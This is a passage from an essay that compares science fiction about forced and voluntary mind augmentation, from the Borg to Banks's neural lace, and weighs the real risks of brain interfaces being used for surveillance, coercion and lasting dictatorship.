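By the time of the film *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996), the Borg can begin converting someone by injecting microscopic machines, and the victim's skin turns grey within moments. The film also introduces a Borg Queen. Its writers, Brannon Braga and Ronald D. Moore, defended her as a dramatic necessity because the heroes couldn't talk to mindless drones. But she changes what viewers fear, because in the earlier episodes nobody seems to be in charge and there is no tyrant to overthrow. With a queen giving orders, the Borg look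 more like an ordinary dictatorship, though its subjects are unusually obedient.

### Freed without being asked

"I, Borg" (1992) shows the reverse, a Borg becoming an individual. The *Enterprise* rescues an injured young Borg, and the crew plan to send him home carrying a program that would destroy the rest. Cut off from the other Borg, he is lonely without their voices in his head. The engineer, Geordi La Forge, names him Hugh. Picard tests him by pretending to be Locutus and ordering him to help assimilate the crew, and Hugh refuses, saying "I" for the first time. Picard gives up the plan. Hugh could stay, but he goes back so that the Borg will not come after his new friends.

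The crew hope that Hugh's sense of self will spread. In "Descent" (1993) it does, and his shipmates can no longer work together. They have no idea how to live as individuals, so they follow an android, Lore, who promises them a purpose. Hugh is bitter that the humans gave him individuality and sent him back without thinking about what it would do to everyone else.

*Star Trek: Voyager* explores the same difficulty over four years. The Borg took Annika Hansen as a small child, and she grew up as Seven of Nine. Captain Kathryn Janeway cuts her link to them, and in the 1997 episode "The Gift", Seven's body starts rejecting her implants and she demands to go back. Janeway refuses and has the ship's doctor remove most of the machinery. Seven objects that people who claim to value freedom are denying her a choice. Janeway replies that Seven lost the ability to choose rationally when the Borg assimilated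 her, and that she will decide for Seven until it returns. Seven tells Janeway that this makes her no different from the Borg.

Janeway has a reasonable case, because Seven's wish to remain Borg is weak evidence of what she would freely choose if the Borg put it there. But the same argument would justify overruling a converted person for as long as they disagreed with Janeway, and Seven was assimilated as a child, so she has no earlier adult wishes to consult. The series supports Janeway by having Seven gradually come to value her freedom, although she keeps her Borg name and some of her implants, and misses the voices of the other Borg.

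In "Survival Instinct" (1999), Seven, like Janeway, has to decide for people who cannot decide for themselves. Years earlier, a crash had cut Seven and three other drones off from the rest of the Borg. The others began to remember their former lives. Seven, whom the Borg had taken as a child, was terrified of being alone and forced them back into a link. When they find her again, they have escaped the Borg but still share one another's thoughts, and they want her help to separate. They then fall into a coma. They could return to the Borg and live a normal lifespan, or be separated and die within about a month. Seven chooses separation, because "survival is insufficient". Unlike Janeway, she knows that the people she is deciding for wanted to be separated.

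Geraghty summarises an argument by Lynette Russell and Nathan Wolski that the Borg resemble the heroes' own Federation, which also spreads its values across the galaxy, though by gentler means. Seven's quarrel with Janeway supports this reading. The Borg are harder to explain as leftover Cold War communists, because they became famous in 1990, just after communist governments across Eastern Europe had fallen.

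### Skill without freedom

The Borg make everyone part of one mind. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), the slaves of a civilisation called the Emergents keep separate minds, but each can think about almost nothing except a single subject. Vinge, a mathematician who also popularised the idea of a technological singularity, set the story in a future where nobody has managed to build human-level AI, and the Emergents use the slaves in its place.

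The Emergents ambush a fleet of interstellar traders, the Qeng Ho, and infect many of them with a virus that lives in the brain. Technicians use magnetic equipment outside the skull to make the virus release chemicals at chosen places, which fixes a person's attention on one speciality. The Emergents call this Focus. Focused translators, programmers and scientists work with exceptional skill and persistence but hardly notice friends, food or dirt. Their managers connect their work as if the workers were components of a computer. The Focused want only to continue working, so they are not miserable.

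Focus is a harder case than the Great Operation because it takes away much of a person's life but preserves and even sharpens the ability that others admire. Pham Nuwen, a legendary trader living in disguise among the captives, once dreamed of uniting humanity and failed. He sees that Focus could give him the reliable organisation he lacked, and for a long time he intends to take it over rather than end it. He changes his mind only when he faces what it has done to particular people.

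Vinge also makes readers benefit from Focus. The chapters about the Spiders, the aliens both fleets have come to study, read like a cosy story of inventors and their children, with English-sounding names and even motor cars. Readers later learn that the Focused translators created this version, so anyone who enjoyed it was enjoying the work of slaves. The translators' leader, Trixia Bonsol, could hardly have done it so well without Focus.

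Doctors can reverse the condition, but people do not simply go back to who they were. Ezr Vinh has spent years hoping to get Trixia back, but after her release she cares more about the Spiders than about resuming their life together. Anne Reynolt led a rebellion against the Emergents before they captured her, and she now manages the Focused while Focused herself. Once free, she joins Pham to fight the Emergents again.

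### Unity without machines

In the television series *Pluribus*, which began in November 2025, a virus converts people without any machinery. Astronomers receive a signal from space that encodes a genetic sequence, and scientists build it. The resulting virus joins nearly everyone on Earth into one mind, and more than 800 million people die in the process. Thirteen people are immune, including Carol Sturka, a bad-tempered novelist in Albuquerque whose partner is among the dead.

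Crime and war stop, and the converted share all their knowledge, so a restaurant waitress can fly an airliner. They are gentle, seem happy, and will give Carol anything she asks for. But they have lost their privacy and, apparently, any will of their own. Carol eventually persuades Zosia, the woman they send to look after her, to say "I" instead of "we", but neither she nor the viewer can tell who is speaking. In the first season Carol finds signs that it may be possible to undo the joining, but the converted won't tell her how.

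Vince Gilligan, who created *Pluribus*, has said that he had the idea years before ChatGPT appeared and was not thinking about AI. Viewers may still see AI in the series, but nothing in its plot depends on a machine. It therefore helps separate the fear of machines from the fear of losing one's individuality, which the Borg combine.

| Work | Means of conversion | What people lose | Machine in the body | Minds linked | Reversible |
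|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *We* | X-rays to the brain | Imagination | No | No | No |
| Tripods novels | Metal Cap | The will to question or resist | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Doctor Who* (1960s) | Replacement parts and changes to the brain | Emotion | Yes | No | Partly, if caught early |
| *Star Trek* | Implants | Name and will | Yes | Yes | Yes, with lasting effects |
| *A Deepness in the Sky* | Virus, steered from outside | Interest in almost everything | No | No | Partly |
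| *Pluribus* | Virus | Privacy and separate will | No | Yes | Perhaps |

Only the Borg have both machines in their bodies and linked minds. Fiction can evidently evoke the fear of either one without the other. In all six stories, someone decides for other people what they will become, and the change makes it hard or impossible for them to object afterwards. Stories in which people choose augmentation and can change their minds raise different questions, even when the hardware is the same.

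*Pluribus* comes closest to testing whether consent would make conversion acceptable. Kusimayu, an immune girl in Peru, wants to join her family, so the others prepare a version of the virus for her and sing with her until it takes effect. Then the singing stops, and the villagers pack up and leave. Kusimayu loved her pet goat when she agreed to join, but now she ignores it as it runs after her, bleating.

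Carol never agrees. The others tell her that they would need stem cells from her body to convert her, and that they will not take them without her permission. This seems to limit what they will do, until she discovers that they are making the stem cells from eggs she once had frozen.

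## Fiction in which people choose to be augmented

Stories about volunteers come closer to what Musk and Altman propose, since neither wants to force anyone to merge. In many of these stories, people freely agree to the first step and later find out how hard it is to go back.

### Volunteers who cannot resign

Cordwainer Smith was the pen name of Paul Linebarger, an American expert on psychological warfare. His *Scanners Live in Vain* is set in a future where anyone awake in deep space suffers a "Great Pain" that makes them long for death, so passengers sleep through the journey. The crews are convicts called habermans. Surgeons have cut their brains off from every sense but sight, and they control their bodies through instruments in their chests. The scanners who supervise them volunteered for the same operation, and people honour them for it.

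A scanner leads the life that Clynes and Kline later wanted to spare their astronauts. Martel, the hero, has to keep reading his own dials to find out whether he is hurt. He once noticed that his shirt was damp and found that leaning against a vibrating machine had worn a hole in his side. Scanners can "cranch", using a special wire to get their senses back briefly, but doing it too often is dangerous. Martel, who is married, has spent eighteen days of the past year cranched.

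When he volunteered, he swore to "yield all my rights without exception" to the government and the scanners' guild. No scanner has ever resigned, and the only way to leave is to die in space.

Then a scientist, Adam Stone, finds that people can travel awake and unharmed if the ship's walls are full of living oysters. His discovery could end the scanners' suffering, but their leader, Vomact, calls an emergency meeting and proposes killing him, because if Stone has succeeded, "Scanners live in Vain". Fifteen of the 47 scanners present vote against it.

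Smith makes the majority understandable. They have given up almost everything for this work, and Vomact can point out that the guild's discipline has kept space free of war. Martel sees the plan as murder because he happens to have come to the meeting cranched. His friend Chang also votes against it, but won't help him stop it once the guild has decided. Parizianski, who had argued that Stone might be right, accepts the job of killing Stone, and Martel has to kill Parizianski to save him.

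Stone then reverses the operation for the scanners, and Martel wakes up able to hear his wife, Luci. She laughs as she tells him that some of the others didn't want to be normal again, "But Stone and his Chiefs persuaded them." Smith doesn't explain how. The guild survives, with its members as pilots and Vomact as Chief for Space. But Stone says the authorities are letting the habermans die as the ships come in, because nobody needs them any more. The habermans had the same operation as the scanners, but they were convicts and had no guild to bargain for them.

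### A poor customer

In M. T. Anderson's *Feed* (2002), a novel for teenagers, nearly three-quarters of Americans have the feed, an implant that connects their brains to a commercial network. Most got it as babies because their parents wanted them to have it. They use it to chat silently, look things up and share memories. Companies use it to study what users want and advertise to them, even in their dreams.

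The narrator, Titus, isn't stupid, but he has very few words for what he feels. He calls good things "meg" and dull ones "null", and his father talks in much the same way. Titus can look up any word, but he seldom has a reason to. Advertisements and bits of songs interrupt his story, so the reader has to read them too.

His girlfriend, Violet, got her feed when she was seven. Her father had held out against it until he went to a job interview where the two interviewers sent him a message over their feeds, noticed that he couldn't receive it, and smirked at each other. He didn't get the job, and decided that his daughter would need a feed. Ball feared that people who refused to merge would be unable to compete with those who accepted. Violet's father gave in to that pressure, although no law required him to.

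Violet tries to resist the feed by asking about a random assortment of products and buying none of them, so that companies can't work out what she wants. Her feed begins to fail after a hacker attacks it, and the damage is worse because she got the feed late. She loses the use of her limbs and many of her memories. Her family can't afford repairs, and FeedTech, the company behind the feed, refuses to pay because her shopping record makes her a bad investment. Violet is dead or dying when the novel ends. The last advertisement repeats "Everything must go" in smaller and smaller type.

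Anderson's satire is broad, with trademarked clouds and a school system run by corporations, but Violet's situation is plausible. Rita Leggett lost the implant that warned her of seizures because its maker ran out of money, whereas FeedTech has plenty of money but sees no profit in keeping Violet alive.

### A back door into everyone

In Ramez Naam's *Nexus* (2012), *Crux* (2013) and *Apex* (2015), an illegal drug called Nexus settles in the brain and links it to other brains. Kaden Lane, a young scientist, and his friends have found a way to run software on it.

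People mostly take Nexus because they want to, and it can help them greatly. Samantha Cataranes, a US government agent who is spying on Kade, hates the drug, but her superiors make her carry it permanently. While linked to a girl born with Nexus, she can face her dreadful past, and she changes sides. Her agency uses the same technology to make a Thai student draw a gun on a drug dealer, whose guards kill the student. The Chinese state imprisons Su-Yong Shu, an uploaded neuroscientist, on a server and gives her scientific problems to solve. She goes mad and later escapes by taking over her daughter's body.

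At the end of the first book, Kade publishes the instructions for making Nexus so that no government or elite can keep it to itself. Musk makes the same argument for giving everybody an AI extension. But in the story, terrorists use Nexus to turn people into weapons, and the American government secretly created one of the terrorist groups.

Kade has also kept a back door, a hidden way into the mind of anyone who runs his software, and he uses it to stop people from abusing others. Shiva, a rich philanthropist, wants the back door so that he can make governments deal with poverty and the environment. Both men mean well, and Kade's aims are narrower, but the people whose minds he enters agreed only to link with their friends, not to either man's aims.

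Naam also advised Urban on the real technology. According to Wait But Why, a member of Neuralink's team said that science fiction had drawn many of his colleagues into the field, and suggested that Urban talk to Naam. Besides writing novels, Naam has 19 software patents. Voices of VR interviewed Naam after a conference speech about how brain interfaces could change the way people sleep, learn, eat and find the motivation to exercise.

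Naam was more hopeful as an adviser than in his fiction. He suggested that people might schedule their own sleep and hunger and turn down their sugar cravings, much as Kade runs a program to keep himself calm. He was cautious about knowledge, though. He thought a person might eventually recall facts from the cloud as if from memory, but that it would be a very long time, if ever, before anyone could download *Moby-Dick* and understand it as if they had read it.

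Musk assured Urban that nobody would be able to read another person's thoughts, because "you would have to will it". Kade's users could have believed the same, since they didn't know about the back door. Urban did raise the danger that a hacker could change someone's vote or beliefs without their noticing, which Naam had already written three novels about. Urban called that paragraph the scariest in his essay but didn't discuss the danger further.

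### People who cannot kill

Joe Haldeman, who was wounded in Vietnam, wrote *Forever Peace* (1997), a novel in which linking minds makes people better and the heroes want to make it compulsory. In 2048, rich countries fight poor ones with remote-controlled robots. The soldiers operating them have sockets in their skulls, called jacks, that link them to the machines and to one another. One of these soldiers is Julian Class, a conscripted physicist. He hates the work enough to attempt suicide, but he values the closeness of the link, which people outside it can't share.

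Marty Larrin, who helped invent the jack, knows that people who stay linked for about two weeks lose the ability to kill another human being. Julian and his lover, Amelia Harding, discover that a physics experiment under construction could set off a new Big Bang and destroy the universe. A religious cult with members throughout the government wants that to happen. Larrin's group decides to "humanize" everybody by linking them for long enough to make them harmless.

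The case for them is strong. If anyone ever completes the experiment, everyone dies, including people who never consented to the risk. Stopping it once isn't enough, because somebody could build it again a century later, and persuasion would have to work on every fanatic forever. Humanized people keep their memories and opinions and lose only the capacity for one kind of act, which most of them hope never to commit. Leaving things alone wouldn't protect freedom of mind either, since the army already puts jacks in conscripts and sends them to kill.

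However, the immediate danger justifies stopping only one experiment, and the heroes manage to stop it. Altering everyone's mind is justified only if no law, treaty or inspection could keep it stopped. Larrin's group cannot show this, and they can't consult the public, because people who knew what two weeks of linking did to them could refuse it. Once humanized, people may well be glad of it, but their approval is weak evidence for the same reason that Seven of Nine's loyalty to the Borg was.

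The plan might also fail to achieve its aim. A jack doesn't work for everybody. Amelia has one fitted so that she can share Julian's mind, and the operation goes wrong. If even a few people could still kill, they would find it easy to rule billions who could not fight back to the death. People who had lost the ability to kill could also still lie, exploit others or give bad orders.

Haldeman clearly sympathises with Larrin's group, and a reader who accepts the physics probably should too, up to a point. Compulsion is easier to justify when it prevents the end of the universe than when it ends war, and the heroes are trying to do both. A small group that kept the means of conversion secret and ready for an emergency would have had a better argument, though it would also have been frightening.

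### The group that lacked a conscience

In Theodore Sturgeon's *More Than Human* (1953), a group mind forms without anyone having to assemble it, because its members need one another before they know what they are. Lone can control other people's minds but can barely speak. Janie moves objects by thought, the twins Bonnie and Beanie can teleport but hardly talk, and Baby, who has Down's syndrome and never grows up, solves problems like a computer. They "blesh", a word that seems to combine "blend" and "mesh". Most of them are outcasts on their own, but the group can build an anti-gravity machine, which they use to keep a farmer's truck from getting stuck in the mud.

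The group's members keep their own personalities. When Lone dies, an angry boy called Gerry replaces him as the head, and Gerry's different personality makes the group dangerous. He kills the woman who has taken them in because he thinks comfort and good manners are weakening the group. Later an engineer, Hip Barrows, finds the anti-gravity machine, and Gerry drives him to a mental breakdown to protect the secret.

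Janie defies Gerry. She nurses Hip back to health and takes him to confront the others, and Hip makes Gerry feel ashamed. Hip then stays as the group's last missing part, its conscience. Other groups like theirs make contact only after this. They have existed for a long time, but did not welcome a group that had no ethics.

Sturgeon's group is an alternative to the Borg, who add people to a whole that stays the same. His group gets better because one member disagrees with its head and brings in an outsider who disagrees with him even more. The story ends happily, but it also shows that a group that respects its members' wills can still ignore those of other people. Lone makes a farmer forget that his wife has died, and Gerry wipes the memory of a psychiatrist who has just helped him.

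### Banks's neural lace

Musk called for a "neural lace" in 2016. The term comes from the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, as Futurism's *Elon Musk is Looking to Kickstart Transhuman Evolution With “Brain Hacking” Tech* explained. Hoffman's *Elon Musk Thinks A.I. Will Take Over* quotes a tweet in which Musk called creating a neural lace "the thing that really matters for humanity to achieve symbiosis with machines".

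Banks's Culture is a society spread across the galaxy in which nobody needs to work. Machines called Minds, far more intelligent than people, run its spaceships and artificial worlds. A neural lace is a fine mesh that grows into the brain and lets people communicate, look things up, and record their minds so that they can be revived after death. Nautilus (2016) traced the idea to Banks's *Look to Windward* and described the lace as a rite of passage that makes the human brain more competitive with AI.

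The second half of that description fits Musk's plan better than Banks's novels. A person with a lace is still hopelessly inferior to a Mind, so the novels don't support the idea that a brain interface would let people keep up with AI or control it. The Culture's people are close to being Musk's house cats. They are well fed, free to do as they please, and safe because the Minds are fond of them. The novels show what life might be like if someone had already solved alignment.

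Banks also wrote about neural laces being used without consent. In *Excession* (1996), a woman looking round a spaceship's collection of torture instruments learns that one of them is a neural lace, like the one in her own head. Other ships despise this ship, the *Grey Area*, because it reads people's minds without permission, which almost nothing else in the Culture will do. In *Surface Detail* (2010), a lace implanted without consent helps the person who receives it. A ship's representative puts it in a slave named Lededje without telling her what it is, and because of it she wakes up again after her owner murders her.

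People in the Culture can do without a neural lace, and they are free to leave. Factions have broken away, including one that objected to a war. But the Minds have no owners or superiors, and if they turned on people, nobody could stop them. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) argue that this makes the novels useful to technology billionaires. Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" and named his family office Excession. Banks was a socialist who loathed the very rich. Boucher and McAvan suggest that these billionaires are attracted to a world where superintelligent machines have replaced politics, and where a secret service called Special Circumstances does evil in the hope of causing good.

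This criticism is unfair to Banks in one respect, because many of his novels are about the people Special Circumstances damages. It is more persuasive as an account of how his admirers read him. They have borrowed his device and the abundance he imagined, but not his view of who should own things.

### One body left

In Ann Leckie's first novel, *Ancillary Justice* (2013), an expanding empire called the Radch augments people against their will. It freezes some of the people it conquers and fits them with implants that make them ancillaries, extra bodies for the AI that runs a warship. The narrator, Breq, was once the warship *Justice of Toren* and had thousands of ancillaries, but the ship is gone and she now has only one body.

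Leckie makes this group mind likeable by letting it tell the story. In the chapters set before the disaster, the narrator is in many places at once. She keeps watch outside a temple, attends to her lieutenant and patrols the streets within the same paragraph, and some of her bodies sing together for pleasure. When somebody blocks the signals between her bodies, each is suddenly alone and frightened. Readers who would fear the Borg may be sorry that this mind has been broken up. But Breq's body once belonged to somebody else. The book reveals almost nothing about that person, and sympathy for Breq makes it easy to forget her.

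The empire's ruler, Anaander Mianaai, also has thousands of bodies. They are supposed to be one person, but after ordering the destruction of an entire people, she came to disagree with herself about what the empire should do next. Neither side can leave or openly oppose the other, so they conspire, each trying to use the ships in secret. One side orders the *Justice of Toren* to kill Lieutenant Awn, an officer the ship loves. The ship obeys, then shoots Anaander. She destroys it, and only Breq escapes.

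Breq became independent by accident. She would never have chosen it and feels it as a mutilation, but it lets her decide for herself whom to obey. Leckie does not suggest that being one person is better than being many. Anaander is ruined because she officially has one will but actually has two, with no honest way to settle the difference between them.

### Haraway's cyborg

Donna Haraway, a historian of science trained as a biologist, defended the idea that a divided or mixed self might be a good thing in her famous 1985 essay "A Cyborg Manifesto". She argued that Western thought sorts the world into pairs, such as human and animal, organism and machine, or man and woman, and tends to put one of each pair in charge of the other. A cyborg doesn't fit on either side, so it can help people imagine living without these rankings.

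Haraway was partly arguing with other feminists, who based their politics on a natural womanhood that all women supposedly shared. She thought this left out many women, especially those who were not white, and preferred alliances between people "related not by blood but by choice". She knew that cyborgs came out of weapons research and corporate capitalism, but compared them to illegitimate children, who she wrote are often unfaithful to their origins. She recognised that a cyborg world could mean total control of the planet, and wanted readers to keep both possibilities in mind.

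Haraway uses the cyborg mainly to think about identity, and says little about whether to have an operation. Her cyborg is nearly the opposite of Musk's. He wants an implant to protect the position of humans, whereas she hoped cyborgs would make people less anxious to defend the border between humans and machines.

Alison Kafer, a disability scholar, replied in *Feminist, Queer, Crip* (2013) that disabled people appear in Haraway's manifesto chiefly as examples. Haraway suggests that severely disabled people may have the most intense experience of joining with machines, but pays little attention to what the machines cost, whether they hurt, or who can get them. Kafer keeps the idea of the cyborg, but would rather apply the word to disabled people's political activity than assume that anyone with a ventilator or an artificial leg is one.

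Donna Haraway praises Anne McCaffrey's *The Ship Who Sang* (1969), whose heroine, Helva, is the brain of a spaceship, and asks why bodies should end at the skin. Helva is born severely disabled, and her parents have to choose between letting her die and handing her over for conversion. She loves flying and wouldn't trade places with anyone. But she grows up owing the authorities for her shell and training, and has to work until she has paid them back. Readers who depend on expensive equipment may notice this debt before the ideas about identity that lead others to admire the ship.

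The poet Jillian Weise, who has a computerised artificial leg, uses the word "tryborgs" for people who like to think of themselves as cyborgs but have no such needs. The word would apply to the phone users Musk describes as cyborgs.

### Leaving, owning and disagreeing

How well these stories turn out depends more on whether people can leave, who controls the system, and whether members can disagree with it than on the hardware. Banks's lace and Anderson's feed are almost the same device.

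| Work | How people join | Can they leave? | Who controls the system | Can members disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Scanners Live in Vain" | Scanners volunteer; convicts have no choice | Not until Stone's discovery | The guild and the government | Only until the vote |
| *Feed* | Parents usually decide | No | Companies | Yes, but it costs Violet her repairs |
| *Nexus* trilogy | Most take a drug willingly | Not from whoever holds the back door | At first, whoever holds the back door | Yes, unless someone overrides them |
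| *Forever Peace* | Conscription, purchase or a secret plan | The change is permanent | The army, then Larrin's group | Yes, but they cannot kill |
| *More Than Human* | They find one another | Perhaps, but alone they are incomplete | The head of the group | Yes |
| Culture novels | Most choose a lace | Yes | The Minds | Yes |
| *Ancillary Justice* | The empire seizes their bodies | Only Breq, by accident | Anaander Mianaai | Not openly |

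None of the three conditions is enough by itself. The scanners govern their own guild by vote, but they vote to commit murder. Publishing the recipe for Nexus takes it out of governments' control but leaves everyone exposed to Kade. The Culture turns out well even though its people control almost nothing, but this depends entirely on the goodwill of the Minds, which people can't secure just by choosing to.

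Disagreement matters most when leaving is difficult. Sturgeon's characters could hardly manage apart, so Janie quarrels with Gerry where a member of another group might threaten to leave. Musk's tertiary layer might be similarly hard to give up. Someone who had thought with an AI for twenty years could find that switching it off felt like losing part of their mind, even if the surgery was easy. They would then need to be able to argue with the AI, and to stop the company that ran it from suddenly changing its position.

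The freedom to have an implant removed also doesn't help people who want to keep theirs. Violet needs FeedTech to repair her implant, and Rita Leggett tried to buy hers. A fair bargain would have to include the owner's right to keep a device working as well as the right to have it removed.

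## How brain interfaces could be used to coerce people

Real brain implants could give others power over their users long before anyone could control minds, which is how forced conversion usually ends in fiction. A government could monitor or stimulate people's brains, an employer could monitor them, and a criminal could hack the implants. A manufacturer could stop supporting an implant that people relied on, and competition from people with implants could make it hard to earn a living without one.

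### Surveillance of thought

To spy on thoughts, a device would have to work on unwilling people in everyday life and detect what they think as well as what they try to say. No such device exists, but researchers have begun to decode inner speech, the silent talking that many people do in their heads.

*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports on four people with severe speech loss who had electrodes in the motor cortex. Two of them silently said sentences that researchers had given them, and software decoded their brain signals by choosing from 125,000 words. It got 26 to 54 per cent of the words wrong. Both people were cooperating and had helped to train the software.

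Other experiments looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. When one woman memorised a row of three arrows, software could identify them better than chance, apparently because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. It could not do so when she had to remember similar movements as a line drawing. As two other participants counted coloured shapes, the numbers that the software detected rose. But when researchers asked participants to think about something like a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish. This kind of device might detect very little from someone who thinks in pictures.

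A decoder trained only on attempted speech, like Casey Harrell's, can pick up some inner speech by accident. Kunz and colleagues tested two ways to prevent this. They trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked on recordings but still needs testing in live use. For interfaces that read inner speech on purpose, they added a password. According to Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech*, users silently say "chitty chitty bang bang" to start or stop transcription. In a test with one participant, the system detected whether she had said the password with 98.75 per cent accuracy.

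Both methods help prevent inner speech from being decoded by accident, but they don't protect users from whoever controls the software, who could remove the password or train the decoder to pick up inner speech instead of ignoring it.

How much a device could reveal also depends on which part of the brain it reads. Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, point out that the motor cortex is the last stage of processing before the muscles, so strong speech activity there usually means someone is trying to talk. A person who speaks English and Chinese makes different movements to say "woman" in each language, but the concept stays much the same. A device that decoded concepts instead of movements might keep working while its user watched a film or thought privately. Sankaran and Chiong still oppose a ban on such research, because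 some patients have damage to the motor cortex and may need a device that reads another part of the brain.

The best-known system for decoding meaning from brain activity uses an fMRI scanner, which is far too big to wear. Volunteers spent 16 hours in it listening to podcasts, and software trained on one person did not seem to work on another, according to Discover's *We Want to Hear Your Thoughts*. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes a system that uses magnetic brain scans and gets 29 per cent of characters wrong, but the volunteers were typing sentences they had memorised.

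*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (Jain, 2026) used 19 scalp electrodes to identify words that one person was silently reading. After about 49 hours of recordings, the results were reliably better than chance and still improving as the data grew, so decoding from scalp recordings may improve further. But the software learns from examples that pair brain activity with the right words, and nobody can supply the right words for a stranger's private thoughts.

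Even an accurate detector would flag many innocent people. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of a million are plotting against the government, and a device classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. It would flag 990 plotters and 9,990 innocent people. A ruthless government might accept that, but punishing about ten loyal citizens for every plotter would give people less reason to be loyal.

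Cruder monitoring is already in use. The Chinese state grid company requires tens of thousands of workers to wear helmets that measure brainwaves to detect fatigue and other mental states, according to Magzter's *Who Owns Your Brain Data*. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain* (2026) says that employees at a Chinese power company have reportedly been sent home or taken off critical posts because of warnings from this kind of monitoring. Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, distinguishes decoding someone's thoughts from using brain data to infer traits or risks. An employer could do serious harm without decoding thoughts, for example by refusing to hire someone because data from a headband suggested depression.

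### Control by stimulation

To control people, a device would have to change a particular belief or loyalty while leaving them able to function. The effects researchers have achieved are much cruder. In the 1960s the Spanish scientist José Delgado stopped a charging bull by remotely stimulating its brain, an experiment recounted in Correio Braziliense's *Como a inteligência artificial já consegue ler pensamentos* (2026). The psychologist Elliot Valenstein later argued that the current had mainly forced the bull to turn, rather than switching off its aggression as it appeared to.

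In people, brain stimulation can produce a mood, as it did in the Parkinson's patient who thought her sudden despair was her own. But making someone miserable is much easier than making them loyal to a particular leader, because nobody knows which neurons to change to create that loyalty.

A government could use a brain interface to inflict pain, which doesn't require knowing how the brain represents ideas. But it would have to detect forbidden thoughts to punish them, and people might learn to think them in ways the detector missed. A police state that only wants to hurt people already has cheaper methods.

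Sankaran and Chiong recount that in the 1970s the US Justice Department and the National Institute of Mental Health funded research on using brain surgery and electrical stimulation to control urban unrest, even though the technology was nowhere near good enough to pacify a city. The researchers looked for the causes of violence in the brains of Black Americans, although racism was among the causes. The magazine *Ebony* investigated, and groups from the NAACP to the Black Panther Party opposed the programme. Oregon and California passed laws on psychosurgery, and other states followed.

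### Rafferty's argument about permanent dictatorship

Jack Rafferty (2021) argues that brain interfaces could make totalitarian government permanent. He builds on the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

Caplan noted that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended when he lost a war, but the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. In a preview of the chapter for the economics site Econlib (2005), he concluded that a regime's survival depends mainly on succession. Its future leaders have to learn from freer countries to keep up with them, and what they see there can destroy their faith in the system. Caplan thought world government was the great political danger because it would leave no freer countries for comparison, and that the great technological danger was anything that helped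 to solve the succession problem. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his concerns about surveillance, behavioural engineering and longer-lived leaders.

Caplan had mentioned brain scanning briefly, as a tool of surveillance. Rafferty adds stimulation, imagines devices in the whole population, and expects the danger much sooner:

1. Totalitarian states fall because of rebellion, disloyal officials or foreign conquest.
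2. Interfaces that read could expose disloyalty, and interfaces that write could punish or prevent it.
3. Nuclear weapons deter foreign conquest.
4. A dictatorship with both could therefore last for ever, while democracies would still sometimes collapse.

Therefore, countries would gradually become permanent dictatorships, even without a world government.

The conclusion depends on dictatorships becoming almost perfectly stable. If each free country had a 0.5 per cent chance a year of becoming a dictatorship, and each dictatorship a 2 per cent chance of becoming free, about 80 per cent of countries would be free in the long run. If dictatorships then stopped becoming free, that share would drop to about 48 per cent after a century and eventually to zero. But if each dictatorship still had even a 0.1 per cent chance a year of becoming free, the share would settle at about 17 per cent. That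 would be a terrible world, but people could still escape from dictatorship.

Rafferty has also estimated the probability of lasting global totalitarianism through brain interfaces within a century, by multiplying five guesses:

| Step | Cautious estimate | Less cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies develop suitable interfaces, and they become common | 70% | 85% |
| At least one government uses them to control much of its population | 30% | 70% |
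| Such totalitarianism spreads across the world | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches everyone | 90% | 95% |
| It lasts indefinitely | 90% | 95% |
| **All five** | **about 0.9%** | **about 5.4%** |

For comparison, Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He repeated the estimate on Econlib (2008), though he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over such scenarios. Rafferty spreads the 5 per cent evenly to get 0.5 per cent a century, and concludes that interfaces would nearly double the risk on his cautious figures and raise it almost elevenfold on his others. The comparison is loose, because some of the dictatorships Rafferty counts might have lasted without interfaces.

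Rafferty's estimate of 70 per cent looks too high. He reasoned that advanced interfaces should be easier to build than artificial general intelligence, which researchers in a 2011 survey gave a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2100. AI has since advanced much faster than brain implants, so the comparison is now weak evidence about implants. He also cites a survey in which 86 per cent of researchers expected interfaces for healthy users within ten years, but a headset that measures concentration would count as one. He is only moderately confident that his estimates are right to within a factor of ten.

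The main objection to the argument that brain interfaces could be used to coerce people is that this would require cheap, widely used devices that can both read and write brain activity in detail. Current evidence supports the objection. The best decoders of inner speech need surgery and a willing user and still produce mostly gibberish from free thought, and no device can implant a political belief.

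Scale is a less decisive obstacle. Rafferty's second step requires a government to control roughly 20 per cent of its people. In a country of 50 million, that would mean ten million operations. A thousand surgical robots, each doing ten operations a day, could complete them in under three years. No company is close to that pace, but automated surgery might one day make this possible.

If Caplan is right about succession, a dictatorship might not need mass implantation. It could test only the few hundred officials who might inherit power, using devices far too expensive for everyone else. The devices would still have to detect loyalty reliably, and some officials might find ways to fool them. But this version of the argument is harder to dismiss than Rafferty's because it doesn't require a consumer market or the ability to write detailed information into the brain.

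Rafferty discusses bans, social stigma and encouraging companies to make headsets that only read brain activity. He doubts any of these would be reliable, because governments often drop legal protections in a crisis and good headsets might increase the demand for implants.

### Intrusion by hackers

A hacker needs a way into the implant, the phone or computer it connects to, or the manufacturer's servers. If the device only reads brain activity, the hacker could expose private data or send false commands to a wheelchair. They could injure the user if the device stimulates the brain.

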